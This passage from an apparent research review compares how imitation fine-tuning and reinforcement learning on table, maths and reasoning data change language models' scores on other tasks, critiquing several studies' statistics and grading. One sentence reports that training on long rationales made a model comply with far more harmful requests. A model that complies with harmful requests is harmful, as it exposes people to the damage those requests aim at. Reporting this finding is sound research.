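Mistral lost more than 20 points with every training set, OLMo hardly changed, and Phi improved. On four general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the reported changes were all below five points. (One entry is inconsistent: the listed AI2ARC scores for Phi after TableBench training imply a loss of 12.3 points, but the listed change is 1.5.)

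Rationales are again an unlikely cause, because Mistral lost about 21 points even when trained on TableLlama's two-word answers. Mistral lost somewhat more with the other three sets, and Phi gained less from the two sets with the longest targets, so longer targets may have made the results slightly worse.

A small learning rate did not prevent harm to Mistral either. Using the same rate, Deng and Mihalcea had measured Mistral's IFEval score at 49.7 after training on 30 table examples and 47.7 after 1,500. The training sets here had between 20,000 and 107,000 examples, and each model went through its set three times. Many small steps can apparently change a model as much as a few large ones, although OLMo and Phi took just as many steps without harm.

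Deng and colleagues conclude that the choice of base model matters far more than the training data. They averaged each model's scores on unseen table tests and calculated how much of the variation among the 12 averages each factor explains. With $R^2(\cdot)$ as the share of variation that a regression on the named factors accounts for, the base model's contribution is

$$\phi_{\text{base}} = \tfrac{1}{2}R^2(\text{base}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[R^2(\text{base, data}) - R^2(\text{data})\right]$$

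This comes to 0.816 for the base model and 0.138 for the training data. But the calculation uses final scores, not changes from the base score. Phi was ahead of the others on many of these tests before any table training, and that lead counts towards the base model's 0.816. The result is useful to a developer choosing a model, but it doesn't show that training data has little influence on whether fine-tuning helps or harms.

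### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same tables

*Reasoning-Table* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the original claim in models trained on tables. Lei, Meng and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on seven sets of table questions in four ways: fine-tuning on answers alone, fine-tuning on rationales, reinforcement learning alone, and fine-tuning on rationales followed by reinforcement learning.

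Stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote the rationales. Lei and colleagues sampled five attempts per question, kept the correct ones, and then used a filter for repetitive reasoning that discarded about 90% of the remaining DeepSeek-R1 rationales. In reinforcement learning, each attempt earned

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} \times (1 + \lambda_1 R_{\text{position}}) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{format}}$$

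where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards the required layout. $R_{\text{position}}$ measures the overlap between the cells that the model cites and the cells that the question requires, so it directly rewards correct lookup. The main runs left it out ($\lambda_1 = 0$). In separate tests, adding it raised the scores on two datasets by 0.6 and 0.2 points and slightly lowered the score on a third.

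The first column of results is the average over the seven training datasets. The other columns show results on unseen data: AIT-QA, which has questions about complex tables from the airline industry, and the TableBench test questions.

| Training | Seven training datasets | AIT-QA | TableBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 86.2 | 51.2 |
| Bare answers | 49.8 | 61.9 | 32.1 |
| Rationales | 56.7 | 62.3 | 51.8 |
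| Reinforcement learning | 60.1 | 89.3 | 58.3 |
| Rationales, then reinforcement learning | 62.6 | 91.3 | 60.7 |

Rationale fine-tuning raised the in-domain average by ten points and lowered the AIT-QA score by 24. The ToRA paper described the same pattern, but this loss is several times larger than any in that paper. Fine-tuning on answers alone, the obvious alternative, lowered the AIT-QA score by just as much. It also lowered the TableBench score by 19 points, while the rationale-trained model stayed level with its base model on that test.

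Reinforcement learning also reversed the AIT-QA loss. It raised the rationale-trained model's score from 62.3% to 91.3%, although the seven training datasets included no AIT-QA questions. The model could probably still read such tables after rationale training but did so less reliably. A mismatch in answer style could have caused some of the loss, because the grader required an exact match. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since reinforcement learning used reference answers from the same datasets and still raised the AIT-QA score.

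Lei and colleagues report that reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by about 30% on unseen data. Compared with the untrained model, reinforcement learning alone gained 3.1 points on AIT-QA and 7.1 on TableBench. Deng and Mihalcea list about 300 questions in the version of AIT-QA they used, and at that size a gain of 3.1 points would be only 1.2 standard errors.

Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate five times as high as reinforcement learning did, and five passes through the data instead of three. Deng and Mihalcea found that raising the rate fivefold, from 0.000001 to 0.000005, cut the IFEval score of a table-trained Qwen2.5 7B from 75.8 to 49.3. Reinforcement learning may well disturb a model less because it trains on the model's own text, but comparing the two methods here can't separate that effect from those of the lower learning rate and fewer passes.

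Lei and colleagues also shuffled the rows and columns of tables in WikiTQ, one of the training datasets. Scores fell by 14.7 points for the rationale-trained model, 10.0 for the untrained model, and 6.0 for the model trained only with reinforcement learning. They present the rationale-trained model's larger drop as a weakness of imitation. But even on shuffled tables, that model scored 57.7%, ten points above the untrained model. Part of each drop may also come from questions that depend on row order, because shuffling can change their correct answers.

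### From writing queries to answering questions

Table training can also teach a model to write programs. In *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning*, Stoisser, Martell and Fauqueur (2025) trained two models to turn questions into queries in SQL, a database language. They then tested the models on CRT-QA, which involves answering questions about tables and doesn't require writing queries.

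The two base models were the instruction-tuned Qwen-7B and a compressed LLaMA 8B that had already learned to write long rationales from DeepSeek-R1. For the rationale version of the training, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini wrote step-by-step explanations of how to build each query. A second model checked them, which left 3,500 examples. The last stage was reinforcement learning on BIRD, another set of SQL problems.

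| Training | LLaMA on CRT-QA | Qwen on CRT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 49.0 |
| Queries only | 33.7 | 45.3 |
| Queries with rationales | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| Queries with rationales, then reinforcement learning | 55.3 | 56.1 |

Training LLaMA to imitate queries without rationales lowered its score by 7.6 points, while adding rationales raised it 2.4 points above where it started. Qwen's score fell by almost the same amount with and without rationales. Its 3.8-point drop after rationale training would be only 1.7 standard errors even with 1,000 test questions, so the evidence that rationales cause harm is weak here too.

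Reinforcement learning raised both models well above their starting points. Stoisser and colleagues show one way the SQL training may carry over. A model was asked whether a racing driver earned different points with Lotus and with Ferrari. It wrote a query for each team inside its reasoning, compared the results, and answered "Yes". Nothing ran the queries, so the model used SQL to set out the lookup and had to read the values from the table itself.

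These gains call for some caution because o3-mini wrote the rationales, helped score attempts during reinforcement learning, and graded the CRT-QA answers. A model that had learned to produce text that o3-mini scores highly might have had an advantage in the final test. The main results also don't include a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so they can't show whether the rationale stage helped Qwen in the end or did harm that reinforcement learning then made up for.

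Stoisser and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning, a much larger difference than in the study by Lei and colleagues. Deng and Mihalcea saw instruction following decline at half that supervised rate, even with LoRA, which tolerates higher rates than full fine-tuning.

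## Does the same loss appear on tasks other than tables?

The evidence on other tasks is older than the evidence on tables. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, published eight months before the ToRA paper, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave up general ability in small models to make them better at maths. They reasoned that a small model has too little capacity to do everything well, so training could concentrate that capacity on one skill.

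Fu and colleagues took their base models from FlanT5, an instruction-tuned family with 250 million to 11 billion parameters. They used OpenAI's code-davinci-002 to generate 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K training problems and kept the correct ones, about 130,000 in all. In the training data, some prompts included worked examples, and some targets contained a rationale while others gave only the answer.

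The test of general ability was BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 26 difficult tasks on subjects such as dates and causes. Each model was tested twice, once with prompts for only an answer and once with prompts for a rationale. The table shows the percentage correct before and after training.

| Size | GSM8K | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | BBH, bare answer | BBH, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
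| 250M | 3.0 → 13.4 | 7.0 → 29.7 | 4.2 → 20.9 | 3.8 → 14.2 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760M | 6.9 → 20.2 | 13.0 → 38.5 | 10.1 → 23.8 | 6.8 → 20.4 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3B | 13.5 → 22.4 | 24.0 → 42.3 | 20.7 → 28.4 | 17.7 → 23.8 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11B | 16.1 → 27.1 | 51.7 → 63.0 | 36.5 → 37.6 | 39.7 → 35.6 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

Eleven of the 12 scores on unseen maths tests rose. The exception, SVAMP at 11B, fell by 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. Every BBH score fell by more than 20 points.

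The trained models probably scored zero because they had stopped giving answers in a form the grader could recognise. Lost knowledge can't easily explain a zero, since many BBH tasks are multiple choice and a model that guessed would get some of them right.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that maths took over capacity from other skills. Fu and colleagues tested two of the models during training. One model's BBH score with rationales was already zero after 10,000 examples and the other's after 20,000, while their maths scores were still climbing. If maths had been taking over capacity, the losses should have grown along with the gains.

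In another experiment, they trained the 3B model only on prompts without worked examples, and it gradually lost its ability to use such examples in a prompt. Plain SFT may have had the same side effect on LLaMA-2 in the ToRA paper.

### Training without rationales

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) measured how well models reason in steps after fine-tuning, but most of their training data contained no rationales. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, common-sense reading questions, or GSM8K. Only the GSM8K targets included worked solutions, which they used because training on the answers alone had failed to raise accuracy.

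Fine-tuning lowered all three models' GSM8K scores when they were prompted to reason step by step. Llama's scores tended to fall more than GPT-4's across the four tests. When the models were prompted to give only the answer, the GPT models generally improved, while Llama's GSM8K score fell most after training on the medical or common-sense answers.

Some of Llama's rationales also became useless. When asked to diagnose a man with a painful eye, one fine-tuned version repeated, step after step, that his blurry vision and pain were a serious condition. Lobo and colleagues cut rationales off partway to see whether the model still gave the same final answer. If it does, the missing steps probably had little influence. By this test, Llama's rationales had less influence on its answers after training on the medical and common-sense sets than after training on GSM8K. Imitating rationales therefore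 did less damage here than imitating bare answers, as in some of the table experiments.

### Adding maths to ordinary instruction tuning

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, made a more realistic comparison, because developers usually finish training a model with general instruction tuning. They trained the pretrained model Mistral 7B on general conversations alone, on conversations mixed with maths problems and short rationales, or on conversations mixed with maths problems and solutions with code.

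| Test | Conversations only | With maths rationales | With maths programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.7 | 72.4 | 67.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 4.8 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 37.0 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProofWriter (deduction) | 32.5 | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| MMLU science and maths | 54.0 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.8 | 72.9 | 70.9 |
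| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| BBH | 55.3 | 53.8 | 54.1 |

Fine-tuning on rationales lowered six of the eight general scores, and the average across all eight fell by 1.2 points. Fine-tuning on programs lowered the same six, but the average fell by only about half a point. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least six of the eight would fall about 14% of the time. These results are therefore weak evidence of a small loss, and they give little reason to think that programs prevent it. The two maths sets also contained different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

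Fine-tuning on long rationales can instead raise scores on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that another team had fine-tuned on 817 maths problems with long rationales. In relative terms, LIMO scored 10.2% higher than the base model on GPQA and 11.8% higher on LogiQA. It also wrote longer responses in subjects other than maths, which Zhou and colleagues think explains the gains.

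Huan and colleagues tested the same model and found a much larger gain on GPQA-Diamond, from 40.4% to 62.3%, a relative increase of 54%. Part of the difference may come from their low base score, because *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the same base model at 49.5% on that test. Zhou and colleagues also limited responses to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut some of LIMO's answers short.

### Published models

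In July 2025, Huan and colleagues published an audit of more than 20 models, including LIMO. They wanted to know whether models that had improved at maths had also improved at other tasks. Their table of transfer scores covers 15 fine-tuned models, nine trained by imitation and six by reinforcement learning. They sorted the tests outside maths into "other reasoning", such as science and programming, and "non-reasoning", such as conversation and following instructions.

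Eight of the nine imitation-trained models improved on other reasoning tasks by the paper's measure, but all nine got worse on the non-reasoning tests. All six reinforcement-learning models improved on other reasoning tasks, and five also improved on the non-reasoning tests.

This comparison is weaker evidence against imitation than it looks, because the two groups had different starting points. Seven of the nine imitation-trained models started from instruction-tuned models, while all six reinforcement-learning models started from models that had only been pretrained. An instruction-tuned model has much more instruction-following ability to lose. On IFEval, OpenThinker2-7B, trained by imitation, fell from 80.0 to 47.7, while SimpleRL-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. Their final scores were less than a point apart.

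DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the two imitation-trained models that started from a pretrained model, rose from 32.2 to 46.3 on IFEval. Reinforcement learning can also coincide with a large drop, as when DAPO-Qwen-32B fell from 83.8 to 59.8. That base score is suspicious, though, because it is higher than the 79.1 scored by the instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

### One base model, trained in different ways

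In the controlled part of the study, Huan and colleagues avoided unequal starting points by training three versions of the same pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 maths problems. Two versions learned to imitate solutions from Qwen3-32B, one with long rationales and one with short ones. The third learned by reinforcement learning.

| Group | Test | Base | Long rationales | Short rationales | Reinforcement learning |
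|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| Maths | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| Maths | MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| Maths | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Other reasoning | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
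| Other reasoning | HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| Non-reasoning | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| Non-reasoning | IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Non-reasoning | HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Fine-tuning on long rationales raised the model's score by 13.3 points in graduate-level science, but lowered it by 7.8 in programming and 26.9 in following instructions. The science gain is about 2.7 standard errors, given that the test, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 questions. Both imitation-trained models' scores also fell on OlympiadBench, a maths test, so the losses were not confined to subjects other than maths. Reinforcement learning raised all 12 scores.

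The training runs still differed in more than the method. Imitation used a learning rate 50 times that of reinforcement learning and made only about 140 updates, while reinforcement learning made several updates in each of its 140 steps. The short run may also exaggerate the damage from imitation, because Ren and colleagues found that scores on other tasks can fall early in training and recover later.

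Broader training data did not prevent the loss. In a second comparison, Huan and colleagues used 232,000 examples covering subjects such as chemistry and business as well as maths. Imitation lowered the IFEval score even further, from 69.2 to 31.7. Reinforcement learning on the same examples raised it to 72.0 but lowered the MC-TACO score by 16.5 points.

### How one test produced an index of 741

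The Transferability Index, as explained earlier, divides the average relative change on other tests by the average relative change in maths, then multiplies by 100. For the model trained on short rationales, the maths average is

$$\Delta R_{\text{math}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{3.0}{13.0} + \frac{3.7}{9.3} + \frac{16.8}{60.4} - \frac{5.2}{27.9}\right) \approx 0.180$$

and the average for other reasoning is

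$$\Delta R_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{6.1}{42.6} - \frac{6.2}{29.7} + \frac{58.6}{10.7} - \frac{2.6}{37.6}\right) \approx 1.335$$

Dividing the unrounded values gives 741.5. In the second sum, ACPBench contributes 5.48, while the other three tests add up to −0.13.

The base model's score of 10.7% on ACPBench probably understates its planning ability. Huan and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions from ACPBench, and guessing among four options would score 25%. Llama 3.1 8B, another pretrained model, scored 0.3%. These scores are likely so low because pretrained models often failed to state a choice in the expected form, so much of the apparent gain in planning may come from better formatting.

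The next table shows what happens without ACPBench. The average change is in percentage points and covers the other three reasoning tests.

| Training | Index with ACPBench | Index without it | Average change without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long rationales | 85.7 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Short rationales | 741.5 | −24.9 | −0.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.9 | +15.0 | +9.5 |

With ACPBench, reinforcement learning has the lowest index of the three, although it has the highest average score on the four tests. Without ACPBench, it has the highest index, and the model trained on short rationales moves from first place to last. (The value of 68.6 listed for long rationales doesn't match the published scores, which give 85.7.)

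A relative change becomes very large when the base score is close to zero. Dividing by a small improvement in maths can also exaggerate losses. On the non-reasoning tests, the index calculated from the published scores is −250 for short rationales and −41 for long ones. But the model trained on short rationales lost less, an average of 16.6 points compared with 24.5. Its index is worse only because it improved so little at maths.

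### Are the instruction-following losses real?

The instructions in IFEval include "write exactly 100 words" and "use no commas". A long rationale can break them if the grading program checks the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Results for the finished version of Qwen3-14B suggest that this happened. The model uses the same parameters whether it answers directly or writes out its thinking first. Huan and colleagues measured 90.5 on IFEval without thinking and 42.9 with it. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, removed the thinking before grading and got 82.7 without thinking and 82.1 with it on the same measure. *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which uses a stricter measure, gives 84.8 and 85.4 respectively. The gap of almost 48 points in Huan and colleagues' results therefore probably comes from the grading. The model trained on long rationales scored 42.3,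 almost the same as the finished model with thinking.

Thinking changes which instructions a model follows. Senthil Kumar found that about 10% of prompts switched between pass and fail at this model size. Across the Qwen3 models, thinking helped with instructions that require planning, such as counting or structuring a response, and hurt with instructions about exact local form, such as avoiding commas. But these effects almost cancelled out, so they can't explain a 27-point loss.

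Grading doesn't explain the whole loss either. The model trained on short rationales scored 41.4, and it presumably had no long passage of thinking for the grading program to misread. Huan and colleagues also print an imitation-trained model's response to a request for a resignation email. The instructions told the model to repeat the request first, but it began by discussing the instructions and repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens. It never wrote the email, so removing the discussion would have left nothing to grade.

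The other non-reasoning tests have similar problems. Turning on thinking in the finished Qwen3-14B, without further training, cut its score from 70.7 to 5.5 on HaluEval and from 44.1 to 2.6 on CoQA. HaluEval asks for yes-or-no judgements, so guessing would score about 50%. Scores of 2.3 and 3.3 after imitation therefore mean the models were not giving usable answers.

In MC-TACO, a model judges whether a proposed answer is plausible. Two of the published models scored exactly 33.9, while the finished Qwen3-14B with thinking and the model trained on short rationales both scored exactly 66.1. These two scores add up to 100, as they would if the first pair answered yes to every question and the second pair answered no. The base model's 67.7 is only slightly better than answering no every time, so a change from that score is weak evidence about common sense.

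### How far do the models drift?

Huan and colleagues also measured how much training changed the models internally. They recorded hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each layer, for the same queries before and after training. They used principal component analysis, which reduces long lists of numbers to a few main directions, and measured how far the average state had moved.

Imitation-trained models usually moved further than models trained with reinforcement learning. On non-reasoning queries, the distance was 118.2 after imitation on the broader training set and 64.8 after reinforcement learning on the same set. The published models differed far more, from 5,486 for OpenThinker2-7B to 0.6 for a reinforcement-learning model of the same size.

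But the distance a model moved was a poor predictor of how much it lost. OpenThinker2-7B and S1.1-7B started from the same instruction-tuned model. OpenThinker2-7B moved about 27 times as far as S1.1-7B, but its average score on the four non-reasoning tests fell by 31.3 points, compared with 25.4 for S1.1-7B.

They measured changes in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token:

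$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The table compares the model trained on short rationales with the one trained by reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Short rationales | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on MATH500 | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL divergence on IFEval | 0.283 | 0.019 |
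| Average shift in token rank | 10.6 | 0.98 |

The last row is about how the base model would have ranked each token the trained model wrote. A shift of zero means the token was also the base model's top choice. After reinforcement learning, most of the text was still close to what the base model would have written.

On one maths problem about the weights of imaginary creatures, 15 tokens shifted in the reinforcement-learning model's response and 390 in the imitation-trained model's. Both models answered correctly. The imitation-trained model's response was much longer, so it had more tokens that could shift, and many of them were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

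These measurements show only that drift and losses are correlated. Imitation led to more of both, but no experiment varied drift while holding everything else fixed, and the difference in learning rates could have contributed to both. Drift also accompanies improvement. The model trained on short rationales changed more on MATH500, where it gained 16.8 points, than on IFEval, where it lost 27.8. The 2026 version of the paper attributes better transfer to on-policy training data, whether or not the training uses reinforcement learning.

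### Which kind of task is a tabular word problem?

The losses look different when instruction following is separated from factual and conversational tasks. The next table shows average changes in percentage points for the three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, excluding ACPBench because its base score is doubtful.

| Kind of task | Tests | Long rationales | Short rationales | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
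| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, HeadQA | +0.9 | −0.9 | +9.5 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | −26.9 | −27.8 | +0.8 |
| Factual and conversational | CoQA, MC-TACO, HaluEval | −23.7 | −12.9 | +9.8 |

Tabular word problems are most like the other reasoning tasks, because the solver has to choose relevant information, work through several steps, and give a short answer that a grader can check. Imitation produced both gains and losses on such tasks. The drop on LiveCodeBench is harder to attribute to grading than the drops on the other two kinds of task, because the finished Qwen3-14B scored 81.0 there with thinking and 51.8 without it.

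TabMWP also resembles CoQA in that the answer depends on information supplied with the question. But the base model scored only 10.0 on CoQA, so low that we can learn little from the test about whether training damaged its reading. Instruction following matters mainly for the quarter of TabMWP problems that are multiple choice.

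## When does the loss disappear?

A short training run can make fine-tuning look more harmful than it is, because scores on other tasks can fall early and recover later. In April 2026, Ren and colleagues showed this by testing models at many points during a long run. Their standard run makes eight passes through 20,480 maths problems with long rationales. Each parameter update uses 256 examples, so one pass takes 80 updates and the whole run takes 640.

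The tests outside maths covered programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), knowledge of many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and instruction following (IFEval). None of the prompts included worked examples. On IFEval, the model's thinking was deleted before grading, which avoids the grading problem that probably affected Huan and colleagues' results.

### How scores change during training

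After one pass, Qwen3-14B-Base showed the weak transfer that earlier studies had reported. Its MATH500 score rose from 77.8 to 90.5, but its GPQA-Diamond score rose by only 2.8 points and its IFEval score fell by 9.9. A single pass at one fifth of the standard learning rate did more harm, lowering the IFEval score by 23.7 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 3.1.

The next table shows results across the full run, averaged over three random seeds. The last column gives the average length of the model's answers on GPQA-Diamond.

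| Updates | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 72.8 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
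| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

All five scores dropped sharply after 20 updates but finished above the base model's. At the end of training, the standard deviation across the three repetitions was less than a point on each test.

The scores probably dropped because the model learned to write long responses before it learned to finish them. After 20 updates, its responses on IFEval averaged 28,300 tokens and the limit was 32,768, so many of them probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. On one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates derived an equation it couldn't solve, noted several times that it was stuck, and used up its tokens without answering. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found the error by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

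The dip also occurs on the kind of task the model is trained on, so it is not simply a failure to generalise. When Ren and colleagues trained the same model on programming problems, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5 to 16.2 after 40 updates, then rose to 66.9.

The recovery time depends on the learning rate. At one fifth of the standard rate, the IFEval score was still 22.6 points below the base model's after 160 updates. Some of the losses in Huan and colleagues' short runs may therefore have been temporary.

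Instruction following doesn't always recover, even in the long run. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base rose from 7.8 to 43.8 on LiveCodeBench, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 26.5 and recovered only to 42.3. InternLM2.5-20B-Base also finished 4.2 points below its starting score on IFEval. All of these models had only been pretrained, so the experiments don't show whether a model that was already good at following instructions would keep that ability.

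### Repetition and overtraining

Eight passes involve both more updates and more repetition than one pass. To separate these effects, Ren and colleagues compared three runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, each with 640 updates.

| Examples | Passes | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
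| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

Eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000 on all four tests. The 13.1-point difference on GPQA-Diamond is about 2.6 standard errors by the unpaired method. The number of updates therefore can't explain the whole recovery, and repeating the same long rationales seems to help.

Ren and colleagues take the third run's top score as evidence that more varied data also helps. But that run processed eight times as much text as either of the others, so its advantage could come from the extra computation.

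Training can also last too long. The next table compares the standard run with three runs of 16 passes. A decaying schedule shrinks the learning rate towards zero by the end of the run, while a constant schedule holds it steady after a short warm-up.

| Passes | Learning rate | Schedule | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
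| 8 | 0.00005 | decaying | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 16 | 0.00005 | decaying | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| 16 | 0.00005 | constant | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 16 | 0.0001 | constant | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Doubling the number of passes did little harm when the learning rate decayed. With a constant rate, the IFEval score fell below the base model's, and doubling that rate also brought back a clear loss in programming. In this most aggressive run, the LiveCodeBench score reached 51.3 after 320 updates, then fell to 30.9. Maths scores also fell, and responses became longer again.

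These rates are all higher than 0.00001, the rate that badly damaged instruction following in Deng and Mihalcea's table experiments. For long rationales, however, 0.00001 gave worse transfer than a rate five times as high, at least over one pass. So a learning rate that is safe for one model and dataset can be too high or too low for another.

### The same problems with different solutions

Ren and colleagues also kept the training schedule fixed and changed the solutions. One dataset has the long rationales from Qwen3-32B in full. Another removes the exploration from these rationales and keeps only the step-by-step summary and answer at the end. A third has human solutions to the same problems from the NuminaMath collection. These are short and of mixed quality, and some skip steps.

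The last dataset replaces the maths problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player could reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 by writing 3 × 5 + 7. Qwen3-32B wrote long rationales for this game too, full of failed attempts and new starts.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
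| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Long rationales | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Summaries only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

(The base score on GPQA-Diamond is 44.1 in this comparison and 41.8 elsewhere in the paper. The difference doesn't change the direction of any result.)

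Only training on the human solutions lowered all five scores. The drop on LiveCodeBench is about six standard errors, while the drops on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond could be due to chance. The LiveCodeBench score was 6.5 after 40 updates, and more training had brought it only about halfway back to the base score by the end of the eight passes.

Shortness alone doesn't make solutions harmful, since the summaries are also short and raised every score. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, but the summaries were also written by Qwen3-32B rather than by humans, and a model from the same family may find that style easier to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because InternLM2.5-20B-Base, from a different developer, showed the same pattern. Its LiveCodeBench score barely changed after training on the summaries but fell from 17.6 to 3.9 after training on the human solutions.

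The Countdown result is the most surprising, because the game involves only simple arithmetic. Training on Countdown data raised Qwen3-14B-Base's programming score by 6.3 points and its MATH500 score by 13.7. InternLM2.5-20B-Base gained less than a point on MATH500 from the same data and lost 11.5 points on IFEval.

Training on long rationales also made Qwen3-14B-Base more likely to comply with harmful requests. It complied fully with 20.0% of them before training, 53.7% after training on long rationales, and 23.3% after training on the summaries.

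The wording of the prompts can matter as much as the solutions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent memorisation in supervised fine-tuning to fixed training prompts. On decision-making tasks, fine-tuning with varied prompts and rationales matched or beat reinforcement learning.

### Does imitation still do worse than reinforcement learning?

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning, using the same maths problems and number of updates as in the standard imitation run.

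| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Long rationales | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 70.9 | 65.9 |

Imitation did better on every test here, the reverse of what Huan and colleagues found. But this was probably a weak reinforcement learning run. Huan and colleagues reached 55.7 on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning from the same base model, far above the 19.7 here. The imitation run also trained on a stronger model's solutions, while the reinforcement learning run used only the model's own attempts. Ren and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general ranking of the two methods, because they did not match total computation.

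In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning by looking at the amount and source of the training data. They noted that reinforcement learning usually gets several attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning gets one solution. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on about 17,000 maths problems with eight attempts at each, and then tried to match the result through supervised fine-tuning.

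The solutions for imitation came from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had just gone through reinforcement learning. The small datasets contained one correct solution per problem. The large datasets contained about 138,000 solutions, matching the number of attempts in reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score on 12 tests outside the maths training.

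| Source of the solutions | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
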